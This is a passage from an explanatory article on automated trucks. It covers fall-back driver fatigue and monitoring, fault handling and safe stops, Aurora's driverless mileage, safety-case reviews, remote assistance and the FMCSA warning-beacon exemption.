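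Waymo relies on breaks instead. Test drivers regularly rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale, and a rating of six or more is a signal to consider a break. Supervisors can also offer a break or move a tired driver to work off the road. When start times have to change, the framework recommends moving them later from one day to the next, because this disrupts sleep less than moving them earlier. Self-rating can miss early fatigue, since vigilance can drop well before a person feels sleepy.

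Favaro and colleagues found that putting a second person in the cab, as Uber did again after the Tempe crash, is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. The second person sits to one side and so can't see the driver's face properly. Colleagues are reluctant to report each other, and they time their breaks to suit each other. Each may assume that all is well until the other speaks up, and both can get drowsy.

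If two people each miss half of all failures, and their lapses are unrelated, together they miss only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). But two people on the same dull road tend to get bored at the same time. If the second person notices only one in five of the failures that the first one misses, together they miss 40% (0.5 × 0.8). The company has then doubled its labour cost to reduce misses by ten percentage points. The second person might be more useful as a relief driver who takes over the watch every half hour.

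Engagement tasks are meant to prevent boredom directly. Drivers can comment on the car's behaviour or label what they see, much as Morrison did for Embark. If a driver has had nothing to do for a while, the car asks a question about the driving conditions, and she answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. She may ignore it if the traffic needs her attention. Otherwise, if she misses a question, the car may ask another, and if she misses that too, support staff may call her. Earlier research cited by Favaro and colleagues found that such tasks improve performance only briefly, so the car has to keep asking questions. Favaro and colleagues report no measured effect for Waymo's tasks or for the programme as a whole.

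They also point out that drivers of late-stage prototypes have less to do, so their attention may need more help than at earlier stages. Some industry guidance, however, suggests that these drivers may need less specialized training.

### An absent mind behind open eyes

Cameras are good at detecting closed eyes. In Waymo's scheme, software tracks the driver's eyelids, eyes and head, and alerts her with a tone, a flashing light or a vibrating seat. It also sends the video to several remote reviewers, who each judge how drowsy she is without knowing whether the software has flagged her. Eyelids that stay shut for two seconds count as a clear sign of drowsiness, and more than four seconds suggests that she is falling asleep. The European Union made drowsiness warnings compulsory in new vehicles in 2024, with distraction warnings to follow by 2026, according to TNO's *Safe co-drivership with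 AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024).

Daydreaming is much harder to detect. Jan Souman, a human-factors scientist at the Dutch research organization TNO, says that nobody can look inside a driver's head, so a monitoring system has to infer what she is aware of from behaviour such as eye movements. Even perfect measurements can lead to the wrong inference, as they would have for the drivers on Volvo's test track who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

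Waymo's questions may work better for this purpose than its cameras. A driver who correctly answers a question about the traffic has taken in at least some of it, whereas a camera shows only where she was looking. Still, she could know exactly where every vehicle is and wrongly trust the truck to avoid them. Asking her what the truck was about to get wrong would come closer to testing that trust, but only someone who already knew the answer could check hers.

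Monitoring has another risk at Level 3, where the system uses it to decide whether the driver can take over. Souman points out that a system that wrongly classifies a sleeping driver as awake could hand over control at a critical moment. He adds that most systems suit people of average size in common situations, and may do worse with unusual postures or difficult light. A truck should therefore treat the camera as one piece of evidence and keep control until the driver steers or brakes properly.

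### Does a truck with a driver in it pay?

As with Level 3 trucks, the commercial objection to most of these designs is that the company pays for the automation and still pays a full-time driver. Defenders reply that fewer crashes and lower fuel bills could justify the cost.

We can check the reply roughly. The trucks in Teoh's study had about one crash per million miles, so a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would have about one every ten years. A collision warning that prevents 22% of crashes would prevent 0.022 crashes a year for that truck. If a crash costs the company $100,000, a figure assumed here, the warning is worth about $2,200 a year. If close following saves 5% of the same truck's fuel, at 7 miles to the gallon and $4 a gallon, it is worth about $2,900 a year.

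Together, the two come to about a tenth of the roughly $50,000 that Viscelli's drivers earned in 2020. That would easily pay for a warning system or emergency braking, which may cost a few thousand dollars and last for years, but probably not for the sensors, computers and duplicate brakes a truck needs to drive itself. The balance of costs and benefits looks better to a regulator than to a haulage company, because many of the people a safer truck protects are in other vehicles, and the company doesn't pay for all of their injuries.

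Much of the objection doesn't apply to human-led platoons. Running three trucks with one driver saves two wages, or about $33,000 per truck on the same figures, minus the cost of bringing the trucks together and waiting for the last one. But Lu and colleagues themselves say the main economic value of automated trucks comes from running longer than the law lets a person drive. A human-led platoon has to stop when its driver reaches that limit, unless another driver is waiting to take over.

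## Removing the fall-back driver from the cab

A Level 4 truck does not need a fall-back driver because it provides its own fallback. But a driver also does other work, such as following a police officer's hand signals and setting out warning triangles. Developers have to give that work to another person or a machine, or keep the truck out of situations that require it.

### How a truck handles its own failures

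The truck must first detect the fault. A dead sensor is easy to detect because its data stop arriving. If a stone knocks a sensor a few degrees out of line, the data keep coming but are wrong, and the truck can discover this only by comparing them with data from other sensors.

A truck without a fall-back driver needs parts that can take over when others fail. It typically has two ways to brake and two ways to steer, separate power supplies, and a second computer that can at least bring it to a stop. In a conventional truck, the driver provides some of this backup, because she can still turn the wheel with effort if the power steering fails.

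Duplicate parts help much less if one cause can disable both. Suppose each of two brake controllers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, such as water in a common connector, the truck will lose both about once in a million hours. Engineers therefore try to keep the two systems' wiring and power separate.

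Finally, the truck must reach a minimal risk condition. Suppose a driverless truck on the Laredo run is travelling at 65 mph when its long-range forward sensor fails, and its other sensors can reliably detect obstacles only within 60 metres. If the truck takes half a second to respond to an obstacle and then brakes as hard as the US federal standard requires, it can stop within 60 metres only from about 48 mph or less. Slowing gently to that speed, at 2 m/s², takes nearly four seconds and 95 metres. While it slows, the truck relies partly on what the sensor detected before it failed, which is usually still accurate unless another vehicle has moved into the truck's path.

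The truck then has three places to stop. The times below are illustrative.

| Place | Time after the fault | What the truck must still do | Main danger once it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its lane | 15 seconds | Brake and hold the lane | Traffic hits it from behind at full speed |
| On the shoulder | Up to a minute | Change lanes and find a clear, wide shoulder | Traffic passes very close, and some drifts onto the shoulder |
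| Beyond an exit five miles ahead | About 6 minutes | Keep driving, then handle a ramp and perhaps a junction | Little, if there is somewhere to park |

Stopping in lane is the easiest maneuver for the damaged truck but leaves it in the most dangerous place. An interstate shoulder is typically 10 feet wide and the truck is 8.5 feet wide, which leaves 18 inches to spare. The exit is the best place to stop, but the truck has to drive for six more minutes with a sensor missing to reach it. If the chance of a second serious fault were 1 in 1,000 per hour, the chance of one on the way would be about 1 in 10,000, which is probably worth risking to get off the interstate. The truck should stop much sooner if its brakes are failing or if ice is slowly covering every sensor.

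Aurora designed its system to pull over to a safe location by itself and resume the trip when it can, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). Financial Express reports that Texas law requires an automated vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if a system failure prevents it from driving.

None of this helps with silent failures. If two computers run the same software and it misreads the cones, their outputs will match, and the truck will keep driving. A Level 4 truck shares this weakness with a Level 3 truck, but has nobody on board who might happen to notice the error.

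### Why Daimler aimed directly for Level 4

Daimler Trucks announced in 2018 that it would go straight to Level 4. The company had earlier shown a driver using a tablet while his truck drove itself along a German motorway. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, Daimler's head of strategy, Peter Vaughan Schmidt, told investors and journalists in Portland, Oregon, that the company chose Level 4 because that driver would have seconds in an emergency to put the tablet down and switch his mind back to driving.

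Zhang's experiments confirm that having to put down a tablet delays a driver's takeover, but mounting the tablet largely removes this delay. Switching attention back to driving is harder to speed up, and that is the better reason for skipping Level 3.

Schmidt also said that the product had to be 100% reliable, not 99.5%. No machine is completely reliable, but if 1,000 trucks each made one trip a day and 99.5% of trips went well, five trips a day would go wrong.

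Executives at Starsky, Bosch and Bendix were also sceptical of Level 3 that year, partly because they saw little commercial benefit in it. Skipping Level 3 suited Daimler commercially too, so the company might well have done so without the safety argument, though that argument may still be right.

### Aurora's trucks and the person in the front seat

Aurora began running trucks without a driver on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025. Some runs had a person in the back seat and others had nobody on board, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025). On 16 May, Aurora announced it was putting a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck maker PACCAR.

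Aurora told Heavy Duty Trucking that no safety or technical problem had prompted the request. It said the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns, and could have sat in any seat. If so, it is odd that PACCAR wanted him in the driver's seat. PACCAR may have wanted someone within reach of the wheel, or someone other motorists could see. The arrangement was awkward for the observer because, after a crash, the public would have seen a man in the driver's seat and might have assumed he should have intervened.

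In July 2026 Aurora launched trucks built by International with nobody in the front seats. On some trips a member of its roadside-assistance team may ride in the back, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving. FreightWaves cites a Morgan Stanley analyst who wrote that PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer. Whether a truck carries an observer therefore depends on its manufacturer as well as on the automation.

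All the mileage figures come from Aurora. The total passed 100,000 driverless miles in early October 2025, according to Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). It reached nearly 440,000 by the end of June 2026 and more than 500,000 by 8 October. Until July, an observer was on board for most of these driverless miles. Growth has slowed. Aurora added about 150,000 miles between October and January, but apparently not much more than 60,000 in the three months after June.

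The trucks also drove in selected conditions. Aurora (2026) says bad weather restricted its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025. It has since approved driving in rain, fog and heavy wind, so its newer miles should be harder.

### What half a million miles can show

Half a million miles without a death is almost no evidence about whether Aurora's trucks are safer than ordinary ones. Large-truck crashes killed 4,136 people in the United States in 2018. If large trucks cover about 300 billion miles a year there, that is about 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over 500,000 miles is 0.007. For a fleet with a death rate a hundred times as high, the expected number would be 0.7, and there would still be about an even chance of no deaths.

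To show with 95% confidence that its trucks are no deadlier than average, Aurora would need them to drive about 214 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000014) without a death. Aurora plans to have 200 trucks by the end of 2026. If each covered 200,000 miles a year, they would take more than five years to drive that far. The 30,000 trucks it hopes to have by 2030 would take about two weeks, but they would already be on public roads by then.

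Even 214 million miles would not be a fair test. Interstates have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so Aurora should have to beat a rate lower than 1.4. Aurora also keeps changing its software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The release it announced in February was the fourth since the 2025 launch.

Ordinary crashes are more frequent, so counting them gives an answer sooner. In October 2025 Aurora claimed "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over its first 100,000 driverless miles. The trucks in Teoh's study had about one crash per million miles, so they would have had about 0.1 crashes over the same distance. Aurora's claim also excludes crashes that Aurora attributes to someone else. A count of all crashes, with an outside body deciding who caused each one, would be more useful.

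### Arguing that a truck is safe

Because miles accumulate so slowly, developers also rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a truck is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which needs evidence. For example, evidence that the truck stops safely if a forward sensor fails might come from simulations and from track tests in which engineers switch the sensor off at various speeds. A critic can then challenge a specific claim, for instance because engineers tested it only on dry roads.

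The engineering firm Edge Case spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole argument and a representative sample of the evidence, according to Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*. It compared these with federal guidance and several industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for automated vehicles, and ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics. Edge Case found the safety case well structured, in line with good practice and actively maintained.

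The review is useful because a company that wrote its safety case only for show would probably fail it. But a well-structured argument can contain a false claim, and a reviewer who checks only a sample of the evidence may miss it. The review also didn't measure how often the trucks crash.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he had no part in selecting the project, carrying out the review or influencing its findings. Even so, reviewers may hesitate to embarrass a company whose chief executive helps oversee their employer. A second review by a firm with no such tie would carry more weight, particularly if Aurora published the evidence the reviewers saw.

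### Help from a distance

If the link to a remote assistant fails, the truck loses her advice but can still stop safely. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance, so she depends on fast, reliable mobile coverage. If she must respond within seconds, she is still a fall-back driver, though she works in an office. She is under the same time pressure as a driver in the cab, but has a narrower view and can't feel the truck move.

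Early developers planned on a good deal of remote driving. IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People* (March 2019) described trials in which the Swedish company Einride ran electric trucks between two warehouses, and a person had to take over remotely in roughly 10% of the tests. Einride hoped to reach ten vehicles per person. Starsky planned to have people drive its trucks remotely from the distribution centre to the highway, where the automation would take over. These figures are out of date, and the current number of driverless trucks per person does not appear to be public.

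One person who has to catch silent failures in ten trucks by watching ten screens has a worse attention problem than a fall-back driver. Each truck fails as rarely as before, and she is looking at any one truck only a tenth of the time.

If the trucks call her when they need advice, the problem is much smaller, and her employer can control it by changing the number of trucks she handles. Suppose each truck needs three minutes of help every four hours. With ten trucks, she gets a call every 24 minutes on average and is busy for an eighth of her shift. If the trucks become ten times better, the calls from ten trucks drop to one every four hours, and she will be bored. But her employer can then give her 100 trucks, which brings the calls back to one every 24 minutes. A fall-back driver can sit in only one truck, so she has less and less to do as her truck improves.

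Calls don't arrive evenly, however. When the police close the interstate north of Austin, a dozen trucks may reach the closure within ten minutes, and three minutes of help for each comes to 36 minutes of work. The trucks at the back of the queue have to wait somewhere safe. An employer who sets the ratio by the average day will have too few assistants when many trucks need help at once.

The assistant can also become complacent. If the truck proposes a route around an obstacle and she only has to approve it, she may approve the hundredth proposal without much thought because the other 99 were fine. She also has not been watching the road before each request, so she must work out from camera images what a driver would have seen over the past minute. She at least has time to do this, because the truck has stopped or is driving safely by itself.

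Researchers have begun to propose ways to measure such problems. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) models a truck fleet as a team of the automation, a safety driver and an operations centre, and derives measures of how well they hand over control and respond to alerts. A related UC Davis project, *Human-Centered Safety Metrics for Autonomous Trucks*, proposes counting the alerts that nobody acknowledges. If unacknowledged alerts rise whenever one person oversees more than 40 trucks, the company learns that the ratio is too high before anyone gets hurt.

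### The miles at each end

A truck that can drive itself only on the interstate needs a person for the streets at each end. In Viscelli's exit-to-exit model, local drivers move trailers between customers and transfer terminals beside the highway. They aren't fall-back drivers, because they drive the whole time they are at the wheel.

If each transfer takes half an hour, two of them add an hour to every trip. That is a quarter of the four hours from Dallas to Houston, but only about 6% of the nearly 17 hours from Fort Worth to Phoenix, so terminals suit long routes better. Removing the driver also helps most on long routes, because a lone driver has to stop for a long rest. Two drivers who take turns sleeping can also keep a truck moving, but the company has to pay both.

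Aurora wants to skip the terminals where it can. Its trucks already drive 7 miles of ordinary streets to and from the highway in Houston, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026). By May 2026 it was also testing its trucks at weigh stations and truck-stop fuel pumps, with people supervising. Its February announcement described supervised deliveries to customers' sites, including berries between Dallas and Laredo and loads to a sand mine in West Texas. If these tests succeed, some of the local driving jobs that Viscelli hoped for will disappear too, at least at large sites with easy access. Cramped city loading docks will probably need human drivers for longer.

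### Who puts out the triangles?

When a truck stops on a highway or its shoulder, the driver has ten minutes under federal rules to set out three warning devices. One goes about 10 feet from the truck, and the other two go about 100 feet away, one in each direction. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead.

FMCSA (2024) refused the request, which would have covered similar companies and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency considered this too broad, and the request lacked controls for monitoring safety. Aurora sued, but dropped the case after FMCSA (2025) granted it a three-month waiver, which the agency then renewed. In April 2026 Aurora applied for permission lasting five years, and FMCSA granted it on 7 October.

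The exemption is narrow and doesn't certify that the trucks drive safely. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), which quotes the official notice, it lets carriers with Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted beacons in place of the warning devices until 7 October 2031. It covers the rules on where the devices go, their type and number, and steady-burning lamps, the same three matters that FMCSA (2026) listed in an earlier waiver letter to Aurora. Other companies can join by notifying the agency. The main conditions, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), are that the beacons must be visible from front and rear and come on within five minutes, and that the carrier must report any crash involving their use within five days.

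One public comment quoted by CDLLife objects that a light on the cab doesn't extend the warning zone up the road. This matters little on a straight road, where a warning triangle 100 feet behind the truck gives a driver approaching at 65 mph only about one extra second. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, a person can place the triangle as much as 500 feet back, where drivers will see it before they can see the truck or any light on it. That gives them about five seconds of warning at the same speed.

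The beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along an interstate to place them. FMCSA reviewed studies in which motorists braked or changed lanes farther from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026). On the road, Aurora's beacons flashed for a total of nearly ten hours between October 2025 and January 2026. There were no crashes in that time, but it is far too short to reveal a rare danger.

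The beacons may be a reasonable substitute in most places but a poor one near bends. Developers could reduce this problem by programming trucks to avoid stopping just past a bend or crest when they can still stop elsewhere.

Besides setting out warning triangles, a driver can check a smoking wheel, tighten a loose strap or tell a firefighter what is in the trailer. Texas requires companies that run driverless trucks to have an emergency plan explaining how responders can reach the support team, move the truck and arrange a tow. Aurora is arranging repairs through companies that already serve ordinary fleets. According to Financial Express, the driverless trucks that the Wall Street Journal observed could not sound their horns.

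### Losing someone who might save the truck

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, told FMCSA that drivers matter most when complex systems fail. On this view, removing the driver removes the last defence against such failures.

Drivers sometimes save the truck, as TuSimple's safety driver did near Tucson, according to the company. All of Zhang's drivers and most of the drivers on Volvo's test track also coped when the automation failed, but they were supposed to be watching. In DEKRA's silent-failure test, where people were free to read, nobody took over both safely and in time.

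There seems to be little public evidence of fall-back drivers preventing crashes in routine automated freight. Developers could provide it by simulating, for each takeover by a test driver, what the truck would have done without her. A simulated crash would mean that she prevented a real one, while a safe stop would mean that her takeover was unnecessary and may even have made things worse.

Suppose ten critical failures occur in trucks that depend on a fall-back driver, and the driver misses half of them, so five end badly. If a Level 4 truck handles nine of the same ten by itself, only one ends badly, with nobody on board. Adding a person who catches half of what the truck misses would cut the expected number of bad outcomes to 0.5. But if that person also grabs the wheel and spoils the truck's response in one in twenty of the nine failures it would have handled, the expected number rises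 to 0.95, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. De Winter's simulator figures suggest that one in twenty is plausible, since drivers with strong steering guidance spoiled about that share of good swerves.

The argument for keeping a fall-back driver is strong while a truck often has failures it doesn't detect, and weakens as the truck's own fallback improves. A company that removes the driver needs evidence that its truck can handle its failures safely without one, and half a million miles of driving is not enough to provide it.

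The objection is more persuasive when the rescue isn't urgent. If a driverless truck can't get past the closure north of Austin even with a remote assistant's advice, it may wait on the shoulder for an hour until a technician arrives. A driver asleep in the bunk could wake up and get the truck moving again within minutes.
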